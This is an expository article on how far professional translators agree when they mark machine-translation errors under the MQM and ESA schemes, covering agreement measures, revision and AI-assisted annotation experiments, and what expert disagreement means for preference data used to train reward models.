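# What low agreement among professional translators implies for expert preference data

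## How translation errors are marked and how agreement is measured

For the most careful evaluations of machine translation, researchers hire professional translators to mark each error and record how serious it is. Two professionals given the same translation and instructions often mark it differently. Their disagreement matters outside translation because developers of language models also pay experts to judge answers, then train the models on those judgements. Translation is a convenient place to study how expert disagreement affects such data because the annotators are trained, the marking scheme is detailed, and the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) supplies many public ratings.

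*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", machine-translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The verb is wrong because *eingegeben* means "put in", as one enters a password, while going into a place requires *bin eingetreten*. Two professional translators might both highlight *eingegeben* and call it a mistranslation, but disagree about its severity. The first might mark it as major because they think the sentence now means something else, and the second as minor because they think any reader will see what the writer meant. In the scheme WMT has used for its expert ratings since 2021, a major error adds 5 points and a minor error adds 1, and a lower score is better. The sentence would therefore score 5 from the first translator and 1 from the second, even though they agree on the error's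 location and type.

### Marking and scoring errors

The scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), grew out of European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. In its original form, it is a long hierarchy of possible translation errors from which each user picks the ones that matter for the job. Most work on WMT data follows the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google developed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

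For each error, an annotator marks the error span (the stretch of text that contains it), assigns a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, punctuation or awkward style, and rates the severity. Google instructs annotators to make fine-grained marks, so that two mistranslated words count as two errors, but to record only the worst error when a single stretch contains several. Annotators see the whole document and work through it one segment at a time, marking at most five errors in each. A segment is the unit that receives a score, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

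Under these guidelines, a major error "may confuse or mislead the reader", either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a prominent place. A minor error loses no meaning, though a reader would notice it. A neutral level, which carries no penalty, covers matters of personal taste. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" level that many MQM schemes have because they expected the line between critical and major to be highly subjective. They expected the line between major and minor to be easier to draw. The burrata sentence falls on that line, since both definitions depend on how a reader would understand the text, and two translators can guess differently about that.

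| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation (text too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of the weights of its errors and ranges from 0 to 25. Minor punctuation errors weigh so little because they are frequent, rarely affect understanding and are easy to fix automatically. The standard example is a German opening quotation mark in the wrong position. A missing comma that changes the meaning still counts as a major error. When several annotators mark the same segment, the Google scheme averages their scores. The burrata sentence therefore scores 3, although neither translator gave it that score.

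The 5 to 1 ratio of major to minor weights came from a stability test. Freitag and colleagues considered major weights from 1 to 10, drew 10,000 alternative test sets by resampling segments, and counted how often each set of weights reproduced the ranking of translation systems from the full data. The weights in the table did so in 39% of draws for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. Raising the major weight to 10 and leaving the rest unchanged lowered these figures to 33% and 21%. The chosen weights also gave the same system ranking as a separate group of professionals who rated the translations from 0 to 6. These results are a good reason to use the weights for ranking systems, but a weaker reason to believe that one major error harms a reader as much as five minor ones. A later study by Kocmi and colleagues gives some support for that belief. Their annotators marked errors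 and also gave each segment an overall score, and the weights that best reproduced the overall scores were 4.8 for major errors and 1 for minor ones.

Those annotators were using Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues designed as a cheaper alternative to MQM. The annotator highlights errors and labels each one minor or major, without choosing a category, and marks omissions on a special "missing" tag at the end of the text. The annotator then sets a score with the marks still in view, from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). In the team's English-to-German trial, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, against 49 for MQM. Scoring directly also avoids two oddities of the MQM sum. If a passage with two major errors is duplicated, its MQM penalty doubles from 10 to 20, though the translation is no worse. The sum can also count one fault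 twice. The real ESA annotator of the burrata sentence marked both *habe* and *eingegeben*, because the wrong verb had led to the wrong auxiliary, and gave the sentence 70 out of 100. However, the ESA score depends on how each annotator uses the scale. Kocmi and colleagues say that marking errors without categories leaves room for the annotator's own beliefs, whereas a fixed list of error types is meant to get everyone to adopt the same ones.

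### From error scores to preference pairs

Developers of language models seldom collect error marks on this scale. They usually collect preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert explains why with an example in which two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem, and most people would find it hard to score either one, but they can say which they like more. Some interfaces let the annotator declare a tie, while others, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early Claude models, force a choice. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the result to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training.

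A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give any answer a numerical score, or reward. Those scores then guide the training of another model. The link between pairs and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how much higher A's reward is. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the difference is 1, and 95% when the difference is 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so disagreement among annotators shrinks the difference. If three quarters of them prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.1. If they split evenly, it is zero, the same as for two answers that everyone found equally good.

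In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) convert MQM scores into preference labels. They compare one annotator's scores for two translations of the same segment and record which translation is better or that they tie. This discards the size of the difference, so a stray comma worth 0.1 can produce the same label as a garbled sentence worth 25.

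An alternative translation of the burrata sentence might have the right verb but two small slips of style, which both translators mark as minor. Both give it a score of 2. The first translator gave the original a 5 and so prefers the alternative, while the second gave the original a 1 and so prefers the original. Their preferences are opposite because they disagree about the severity of one error, even though they agree about where every error is. The combined result depends on the method. The alternative wins on mean score, with 2 against 3, but a vote between the translators is a tie. Averaging gives the stricter translator more influence because a harsher penalty moves the mean further.

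### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Its weakness is that annotators can choose the same label without noticing the same things, especially when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two translators each read the same 100 segments and flag those they think contain a major error. Each flags 20, and they have 10 in common.

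| | Second flags | Second does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First flags | 10 | 10 |
| First does not flag | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 10 + 70 segments, or 80%. But two people who flagged a random fifth of the segments would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and both pass over 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and so agree on 68% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

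kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how often the translators flag segments. If each translator had flagged 50 segments, 40 of them the same, they would again agree on 80% of segments, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

Kappa in this form treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes-or-no labels and suits scores badly. Krippendorff's alpha handles both, and any number of annotators. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

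alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what one would find by pairing up all the scores at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference, which makes alpha on MQM scores very sensitive to severity. Imagine that two translators score four segments and give 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 5, and 5 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 1, 16 and 0, and alpha comes to 0.64. The 16 is a burrata case, one fault that one translator called minor and the other major. Had both called it major, alpha would be 0.98. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that coefficients which weigh disagreements by size may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, and concede that the weights make the resulting number even harder to interpret.

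Character F1 measures agreement on where the errors are in the text, which alpha and kappa ignore in these uses. It is twice the number of characters that both annotators marked, divided by the number the first marked plus the number the second marked. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that gives a shared character half credit if the annotators disagree on severity. Our two translators marked the same ten letters, *eingegeben*, with different severities, so their character F1 is 0.5. If the second had also marked the four letters of *habe*, it would fall to 0.42.

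Pairwise ranking agreement measures whether two sets of scores put translations in the same order. For each pair of translations of the same segment there are three possible verdicts (better, worse, equal), and the measure is the share of pairs on which the two sets give the same one. Song and colleagues write it as

(C + T_both) / (C + D + T_first + T_second + T_both)

where C counts the pairs that both sets put in the same order, D the pairs in opposite order, T_both the pairs that tie in both sets, and T_first and T_second those that tie in only one. It is the measure closest to preference data. It has no correction for chance: where ties are rare, two people who ranked at random would agree about half the time, so a value of 0.55 is a good deal less impressive than it looks.

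Agreement on the marks themselves is hard to measure because each annotator produces a list of errors that can be any length. Freitag and colleagues instead sorted the MQM scores into seven bins and counted how often two annotators' scores fell in the same bin. Kocmi and colleagues object that the result then depends on where the bin edges are set. The burrata sentence supports their objection, because one bin holds every score above 0 and up to 5.

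| Measure | Outcome for the two burrata markings |
|---|---|
| Same category | Full agreement |
| Seven score bins | Full agreement: 1 and 5 share a bin |
| Character F1 with half credit | 0.5 |
| Squared score difference, as in alpha | 16, as far apart as no error and four minor ones |
| Ranking against the rival translation | Disagreement: opposite order |

For this reason, agreement figures from different studies are not on a common scale. A kappa of 0.4, a character F1 of 0.4 and a ranking agreement of 0.4 have different units (segments, characters and pairs), zero points and rules for severity. Riley and colleagues obtained character F1 values of about a third and ranking agreements above a half from the same set of annotations. Studies can also use the same name for different measures. Song and colleagues compute alpha on rankings, while *Large Language Models for Machine Translation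 Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) computes it on scores. If one annotator is uniformly harsher than another, alpha on scores falls, but alpha on rankings may not change. Comparisons are safe within a study, where the measure and the texts stay the same and only the annotators or their working conditions change.

By a common convention, an alpha of 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The four invented segments above, with an alpha of 0.64, would fall below it because of a single dispute over severity. Almaghout and colleagues use the threshold but doubt that it suits their task. They write that nobody has established what level of alpha is adequate for fine-grained error marking, and that 0.667 may be unrealistic for work this difficult and subjective. The level needed also depends largely on how the scores are used. A ranking of translation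 systems averages over hundreds of segments, so some of the differences between annotators cancel out. This can happen much less in a preference pair, which rests on only two scores. Artstein warns more generally that one overall coefficient can hide where the variation comes from, such as a few hard items or one unusual annotator, and would rather use agreement studies to explore the data than to pass or fail an annotation scheme.

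No measure here shows why two translators differ. One may have overlooked an error. Or the instructions may leave a point open. For example, Freitag and colleagues chose not to rule on whether "1 inch" should appear in German as 1 Zoll, 1 cm or 2.54 cm, and relied on the annotators' judgement. Or both translators may have seen the fault and understood the rules but judged it differently, as in the burrata case. A second look can correct an oversight and a clearer rule can fill a gap in the instructions, but neither will necessarily resolve a difference in judgement. A low agreement figure therefore means little for expert preference data until we know which of these causes produced it.

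### Three questions for expert preference data

Such differences matter to anyone who trains a model on expert judgements, because they limit the accuracy a reward model can reach on a test. If the experts who supply the test labels contradict each other, even an excellent model will seem to make mistakes.

A developer also has to decide what to do when several experts have judged the same item. The developer can average their scores, take a vote, trust some experts more than others, or keep the disagreement itself as the label. In the earlier burrata example, two of these methods gave different answers.

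Hiring experts may not settle what a good answer is. A translator knows that *eingegeben* is the wrong verb, but whether the error is serious depends on who will read the sentence and what they need from it. Somebody may have to decide that before the translator starts work.

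## How far professional annotators agree when they work independently

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) compared the errors that professional translators marked in the same translations when working independently. The study took place when MQM was new. The translators came from commercial agencies and marked 150 sentences in each of four directions (English to Spanish, Spanish to English, English to German and German to English), with three to five translators working on each set. They received written guidelines and a training webinar, and were encouraged to ask questions. Reviewers had picked sentences that needed only one to three corrections, because errors in badly garbled text overlap and are hard to tell apart.

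The team compared the translators in pairs, word by word. Each word had either an error category or no mark. The kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30.

Lommel and colleagues found that translators disagree about which words an error covers, which category it belongs to, and whether something is an error at all and, if so, a serious one. A sentence from their English-to-Spanish set, about a first-year student who "had been to Eton", shows several of these disagreements. All three translators in the example found a word-order error in the opening phrase and a mistranslation in *había sido* ("had been"), where Spanish needs *había ido* ("had gone"). However, one marked only *sido* and another marked the whole verb. They also disagreed about whether the word-order error included the student's degree subject, since Spanish allows two ways of correcting the phrase.

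The quotation itself begins with *Es*, which generally means "is" and so cannot stand for "You're" here. Only one of the three translators marked it. The team asked a native speaker, concluded that the other two had missed a real error, and then found that three categories would fit it:

- It is a mistranslation if the speaker is being informal, because the right word is *eres*.
- It is an omission if the speaker is being formal, because the right words are *usted es* and *usted* is missing.
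- It is an agreement error if one takes the unspoken subject to be *tú* ("you"), which *es* does not match.

In such cases, the guidelines required annotators to choose the first category on the list that applied, which here was "mistranslation". The translator who caught the error chose "agreement". Lommel and colleagues point out that someone who sees only clumsy phrasing, and no wrong meaning, might never arrive at "mistranslation".

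The same sentence also shows how much kappa depends on the unit of comparison. Word by word, the second and third translators agreed least of the three pairs, with a kappa of 0.53, because their marks had different boundaries. Those two agreed perfectly on which categories appeared somewhere in the sentence, while the first translator differed from them because of the mark on *Es*.

Even on this more lenient comparison, disagreement was common across the 600 sentences. In 23% to 27% of comparisons, depending on the language direction, one translator found a mistranslation and the other found none. For terminology errors, the range was 13% to 25%. Translators often confused these two categories, using "terminology" mostly for single words and "mistranslation" for longer stretches. In 8% to 15% of comparisons, one translator found no errors in the sentence and the other marked at least one.

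Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The categories formed a hierarchy, and translators were often unsure which level to use. For example, "he slept the baby" has an error that no specific grammar category covered, so the right label was the general one, "grammar". The training materials also required a knowledge of linguistics that many translators lacked. They could fix a sentence but had no practice naming its errors. The team added a decision tree and clarified the guidelines, but expected some disagreement to remain because translators differ in dialect, education and personal opinion.

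### Agreement on scores and choices

Freitag and colleagues compared the scores from error marking, since most users of error marks need only the score. For each language direction, three of six professionals with MQM training marked each document, rotating through all 20 possible groups of three. With the scores sorted into seven bins, average agreement between two annotators was 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Agreement was only 0.304 and 0.169, respectively, among a separate group of professionals who gave plain scores from 0 to 6 without marking errors.

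This is good evidence that experts score more consistently when they have to point to errors first. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the MQM bins are wide, while each whole number on the plain scale counts as a different answer. The bins may also explain part of the difference between the two languages. Machine translations from Chinese had an average error score of 5.3, against 2.4 for those into German, so more of the German scores probably fell into the lowest two bins.

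Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, later calculated a much lower segment-level kappa of 0.208 from the same English-German ratings, and an alpha of 0.456 for the marked spans. The 0.584 reported by Freitag and colleagues is probably corrected for chance, though they do not say so. One pair of their plain-score annotators had an agreement of 0.008, and two people using a seven-point scale could hardly give the same answer less than once in a hundred segments. The gap more likely comes from the width of the bins. Neither number is wrong, but the same annotators look fairly consistent at 0.584 and barely better than chance at 0.208.

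Yan and colleagues also ran a small test much like the collection of preference data. Six expert annotators each compared two English translations of 40 Chinese passages, one by a professional and one by GPT-4, in shuffled order, and chose the better one. Any two annotators agreed on 62% of the choices on average, where chance would give 50%. Agreement ranged from 50% for the worst-matched pair to 82.5% for the best. The figure for any one pair is rough because the 40 passages came from only two documents. Still, nearly all the pairs were far from consensus, even though they didn't have to mark spans or assign categories or severities.

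Experts do not always agree with each other more than other people do. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports kappas for translators and non-translators who judged translations from WMT 2019. For English to German, the kappa was 0.33 among translators and 0.27 among non-translators. For English to Russian, it was 0.24 in both groups. Translators may well notice things that others miss, as much work on translation evaluation suggests, but their agreement with each other was still low.

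### Three annotation rounds and seventy language pairs

The broadest evidence comes from a study that Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published in October 2026. To find out whether language models could replace human annotators, they first had to measure how well the humans agreed. They used three datasets. The first was the WMT23 data for English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent MQM annotations per segment. The second was Apple's own collection of web text in 70 language pairs, with two MQM annotations per segment from different people. The third was WMT25 data in 14 language pairs, annotated with ESA.

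For the web text, an outside firm recruited annotators who were fluent in the source language and native-level speakers of the target language. It hired linguists for rare pairs when no professional annotators were available. The firm divided each round of annotation among several people, as many as 26 for a single language pair over the two rounds. The results therefore describe the effect of replacing one professional's label with another's, which a developer who buys labels from a large pool also faces.

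The team measured agreement on the marks with F1, as in the previous section, but mostly counted whole spans rather than characters. Two spans match if they share at least one character. To match on severity or category, they must also have the same label.

| F1 between human annotators | WMT23, MQM | Web text, MQM | WMT25, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping span | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
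| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | – |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | – |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 | – |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Even in the best case, only about half of the spans one annotator marked had any counterpart in the other's work. Requiring the same label lowers the figure further. An F1 for major errors falls when only one annotator notices an error, and also when both notice it but one calls it minor.

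On the WMT23 data, annotators agreed more about major errors than about minor ones, as one would expect if a changed meaning is easier to spot than a clumsy phrase. On the web text, they agreed less about major errors. F1 tends to be low for labels that annotators seldom use, which may partly explain both the web text result and the very low figures for some categories, such as 0.07 for terms that do not suit the context.

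The figure of 0.10 for error-free segments means that when one annotator found nothing wrong with a passage, another agreed only about one time in ten. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the passages, around 140 words for the English ones, and to disagreement about minor errors. To see how these combine, suppose a passage has three debatable slips, and any annotator has an even chance of marking each one. One annotator in eight will leave the whole passage unmarked, and the chance that the next does the same is also one in eight. Chatbot answers are often at least this long, so annotators are likely to disagree about which of them are free of faults too.

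Agreement on error-free segments was much higher in the ESA data, at 0.47. The texts, languages and annotators also differed, so the simpler scheme may not explain the higher agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha on the scores was well below 0.667 for both WMT23 language pairs, and below it for nearly all of the 70 pairs in the web text. The exceptions in the web text were Russian to English and both varieties of written Chinese to English. Chinese to English was below 0.667 on the WMT23 data, so the language pair alone does not determine how well annotators agree. Agreement was lowest for pairs that do not include English, where the team suspects gaps in the annotators' expertise or training. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha was around zero or negative. The team concluded that one of the two human rounds was probably faulty, because a language model agreed much better with one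 than with the other. The ESA scores were also mostly below 0.667. Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90, because both annotators gave zero to the many translations in the wrong variety of Arabic.

### Existence, place, category and severity

A single agreement figure can combine disagreements about whether there is an error, where it is, what kind it is and how serious it is. Three smaller studies make it possible to examine each of these separately.

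Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, had two qualified translators check Google Translate's English versions of about 550 Chinese Weibo posts, looking only for errors that changed a post's emotion. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators each mark 300 translations from English to Croatian. Both annotators were Croatian speakers with degrees in English linguistics and experience of MQM. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, developed a version of MQM for Arabic dialects and compared two sets of marks by linguists and trained annotators on 377 items.

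| | Qian | Klubička | Magdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| Do the marks overlap? (F1) | – | – | 0.82 |
| Are the marks identical? (F1) | – | – | 0.44 |
| Category (kappa) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Severity (kappa) | 0.37 | – | 0.43 |

These figures are higher than those of Lommel and colleagues, partly because the methods differed. Klubička and colleagues compared whole sentences instead of words, and their annotators occasionally discussed difficult sentences, so they did not work entirely independently. The Arabic annotation went through quality assurance, which may also have raised agreement. Still, severity had the lowest kappa in each study where the researchers measured kappa for it.

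The Croatian study compared three translation systems, and its two annotators agreed less on whether a sentence had any error as the translations improved. Kappa was 0.80 for the weakest system, an older type that joins translated phrases together, and 0.51 for the strongest, a neural network. Klubička and colleagues suspect that the errors left in fluent text are more debatable, though they warn against reading too much into differences between the systems. If they are right, experts will find it harder to agree about the output of today's much stronger models. The two annotators' error counts still put the systems in the same order. One marked 317, 276 and 178 errors in the three systems, and the other marked 264, 199 and 132.

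Annotators can agree that a passage is faulty but disagree about where the fault begins and ends. In the Arabic study, F1 drops from 0.82 to 0.44 when the marks have to match exactly. Lommel and colleagues found the same problem with word order in translations from German to English. Translators disagreed in only 9% of comparisons about whether a sentence had a word-order error, but in 24% they placed the error differently. When a word is in the wrong position, an annotator can mark either that word or its neighbours, since either could be moved.

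Agreement depends on how fine the error categories are. Magdy and colleagues sorted errors into six broad levels, such as meaning, grammar and spelling. For overlapping marks, they obtained an F1 of 0.66 on these levels and 0.48 on the detailed error types within them. They had designed the scheme because "mistranslation" accounted for 60% of the errors when annotators used ordinary MQM categories, and seemed to serve as a catch-all. Two people who both choose a catch-all label are counted as agreeing, even if they have different faults in mind.

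Qian and colleagues found that their translators' most common disagreement about severity was between a minor error and no error, so part of the low agreement on severity is disagreement about whether there is an error at all. The Arabic study avoids this problem because it compared severities only where two marks overlapped. Its kappa of 0.43 therefore suggests that annotators who have noticed the same fault still often disagree about how much it matters. In one of Qian's examples, the writer uses a slang expression in which "baby" means "me", and Google Translate produced "Scared the baby to death" instead of "Scared me to death". Both translators saw the problem, but one called it minor and the other called it major.

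The four disputes have very different effects on an MQM score. Two annotators who mark different boundaries for the same error still give the same score. Two who put it in different categories also do, with few exceptions. A dispute about whether an error exists usually changes the score by 1 or 5 points, and a dispute about whether it is minor or major changes it by 4. Low agreement on location and category therefore overstates how often experts would disagree about which of two translations is better. A dispute about whether an error exists can reverse that preference, as the dispute about severity did for the burrata sentence.

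### Agreement with oneself

Some researchers have asked annotators to mark the same text twice. If an annotator contradicts their own earlier marks as often as they contradict a colleague's, the disagreement between the two need not come from different views about translation.

In the Weibo study, one translator repeated 100 posts after two months. Kappa between the two attempts was 0.90 for whether an error existed, 0.90 for its type and 0.76 for its severity, far above the agreement between the two translators. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among professional English-Japanese translators. With standard ESA, two translators' scores for the same text differed by an average of 15.9 points out of 100, while one translator's scores for a repeated text differed by 5.9. In a larger trial with revised guidelines and different annotators,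 the differences were 20.0 and 9.7 when annotators saw one translation at a time. In that study, the repeats came within the same job and annotators could go back to their earlier answers, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they were. Even so, both studies suggest that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

Kocmi and colleagues found much less consistency when they had experienced MQM annotators annotate the same English-German documents again after two months. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with one the same annotator had marked the first time. The share was 19% if the category also had to match, 17% if the severity did, and 12% if both did. The correlation between an annotator's first and second scores was 0.19.

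The difference from the Weibo study is large, but the tasks also differed. The Weibo translator answered one question about short posts, around half of which had an error. Kocmi's annotators looked for scattered faults in mostly good translations, and marked about one error for every two segments. An annotator who catches only some of the faults on each reading can easily catch different ones the second time. Kocmi and colleagues think their annotators may have skipped minor errors to save time. The original WMT23 annotators marked more than six times as many errors per segment in the same translations. Inattention may therefore explain much of this group's disagreement, but the Weibo and Japanese results are harder to explain that way.

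### Which annotator was right

Comparing independent annotations does not show who was right, and annotators who agree fully can still both be wrong. The two Spanish translators who agreed perfectly on the categories in their sentence had both missed *Es*. A shared oversight like this counts as agreement under every measure in this section.

Researchers can plant errors in translations so that they know the correct answer in advance. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, which produced sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Their MQM annotators marked the nonsense 76% of the time. If two annotators each miss 24% of such errors, and do so independently, they will disagree about 36% of them and both miss another 6%. Carelessness alone can therefore produce a good deal of disagreement among professionals, since random words are errors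 whatever an annotator's taste.

Planted nonsense, however, cannot settle the harder cases, because it tests only errors that everyone would accept as errors once they saw them. Both translators who labelled "Scared the baby to death" had seen the fault. One of them may have misjudged how much it changed the emotion of the post, or the definitions of "minor" and "major" may have been too imprecise for either answer to be correct. Either explanation would produce the same two labels.

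## Experiments that change how translators annotate

Better annotation conditions should reduce disagreement caused by overlooked errors, but do little about differences in judgement. Several teams have tested this by letting translators revise finished annotations, giving them more time, showing them several translations at once, or having a language model mark likely errors in advance.

### Revising finished annotations

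Riley and colleagues worked with professional translators who regularly do MQM annotation. The texts were WMT23 news articles, with 16 English translations of each Chinese article and 13 German translations of each English one. Three translators first annotated each document independently. One of them, picked at random, then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from a language model. None of them knew where the marks they were revising came from. They could delete a mark, change its boundaries, category or severity, or add new ones.

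| As a share of the earlier marks | Own marks | A colleague's | A machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Newly added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

When translators reread their own annotations, they deleted about one mark in ten but added three or four for every ten already there, depending on the language direction. They had therefore missed many errors the first time. They added even more to a colleague's marks, partly because they had already annotated the same text and could mark errors they remembered. They added the most to the language models' marks because the models had found far fewer errors than the translators had.

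The team tested whether revision increased agreement by comparing the translator who had revised their own marks with each of the two who had swapped theirs.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1, nobody has revised | 0.306–0.322 | 0.324–0.348 |
| Character F1, both sides have revised | 0.359–0.372 | 0.384–0.394 |
| Ranking agreement, nobody has revised | 0.526–0.536 | 0.572–0.576 |
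| Ranking agreement, both sides have revised | 0.566–0.573 | 0.646–0.659 |

Agreement rose only slightly on both measures. After a full second pass, the two sides still gave different verdicts on about 35% of the English-German pairs and 43% of the Chinese-English ones. Some of the rise in character F1 may come from marking more text, because the measure has no correction for chance. If two people each marked a random 10% of the characters, their expected F1 would be about 0.10, and at 15% it would be about 0.15. This objection applies less to ranking agreement.

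### Anchoring on earlier marks

People who start from someone else's marks may accept them just because they are already there, a tendency known as anchoring. Two translators who revise the same faulty annotation may agree only because neither corrected it, so higher agreement after revision does not prove higher accuracy.

Riley and colleagues measured how strong this tendency was by planting false errors. They set aside one document for each language direction and, in every segment of every translation, marked as a major error one or two random words that none of the three translators had marked. The revisers kept an average of 13% of these marks in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, though the researchers had expected them to keep almost none. A few revisers accounted for much of this. The median reviser kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one English-German reviser kept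 78.8%.

Riley and colleagues respond to the worry that people merely copied each other by noting that they measured agreement between separate groups. The translator who revised their own marks never saw the marks that the other two had swapped. A false error that survived in one group would usually have no counterpart in the other, so it would lower the agreement between them. This is a good answer to the worry about copying, but it doesn't show whether the revised marks are more accurate, because separate groups can share a habit. For example, translators who are asked to look again may all start marking slightly stiff phrases that no reader would mind. The team relied on agreement because they had no independent record of the true errors.

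Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested a set-up where anchoring is a greater concern. They hired 21 professional translators to rate English-to-German translations from WMT23 with ESA. For some of the work, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. The translators corrected these marks and then set the score themselves.

| Correlation of scores | No AI marks | With AI marks |
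|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, scores they set | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two annotators, scores computed from their marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| One annotator, two months apart, scores they set | 0.222 | 0.486 |

Agreement rose far more than in Riley's experiment, but here both annotators started from the same marks. The tool supplied 1.51 marks per segment and the translators ended with 1.63, compared with 0.45 when they worked unaided. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the agreement of 0.671 to this shared starting point, and they think it probably also raised agreement on the scores the translators set themselves.

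Translators who saw the AI marks kept reading for themselves. When the team planted nonsense words that the tool had not marked, these translators caught 71% of them, and those without AI marks caught 56%. They also became warier of the tool after it missed such an obvious error, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before the miss and 73% in the document just after.

A better test of accuracy is to compare the assisted translators with people who never saw the tool's marks. The assisted translators' scores matched the separate MQM ratings from WMT23 more closely than unassisted ESA scores did, which suggests that the tool drew attention to real errors. But Zouhar and colleagues advise against using such annotations to judge automatic metrics, because the annotations are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. They also noticed that both the tool and the assisted translators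 ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Preference data could have the same problem if experts see a model's assessment before they choose between two answers, because their agreement may then partly reflect that assessment.

### More time and better-qualified annotators

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that the public ratings are made too quickly to catch the errors that good systems still make. For English to Russian at WMT24, the median annotator spent 34 seconds on a segment. The team recruited 13 professional translators through an editing test and an interview, and had them annotate about 4,000 of the same translations without time pressure.

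These translators used a new scheme called RATE, which has about ten error categories, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The lowest level is for "negligible or arguable" errors, which some translators would not count as mistakes. The team also had a control group annotate the translations with ESA, the scheme WMT had used. Its members were native Russian speakers who had passed an English test but did not need a degree or any experience of translation.

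| | WMT annotators | Control group | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The extra errors changed the ranking of the translation systems. By error score, the human translation fell from first place to third, and Dubformer, a commercial system, rose from fourth to first. The professionals' overall scores also separated the systems better, dividing the eight into seven distinct groups, whereas the WMT scores showed no statistically significant differences among seven of the eight.

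The professionals differed from the WMT annotators in time, qualifications and scheme, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The control group used the same scheme as WMT and still found five times as many errors, so most of the increase does not depend on RATE. But this result does not separate the effect of the people from the effect of the time they took. The control group also had extra examples in its guidelines and saw all eight translations of a segment together. Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have the same annotators try every scheme.

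The control group marked almost as many major errors as the professionals, in less than half the time. But the two groups often marked different things, so similar counts don't necessarily mean that annotators agree. Only 52% of the professionals' marks overlapped with one from the control group, and 65% of the control group's marks overlapped with one from the professionals.

The overlap with the WMT annotators looks more like a case of missed errors. The professionals covered 90% of the WMT marks, while the WMT annotators covered only 21% of the professionals' marks. The 90% figure is too high, though, because the team counted any segment without WMT marks as fully covered. If half the segments had no WMT marks, for example, the professionals would have covered only 80% of the marks in the rest.

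The 2025 paper gives no agreement figure for the professionals, because only one of them annotated each segment. Three people from the control group annotated every segment, and on average 59% of one person's marks overlapped with another's.

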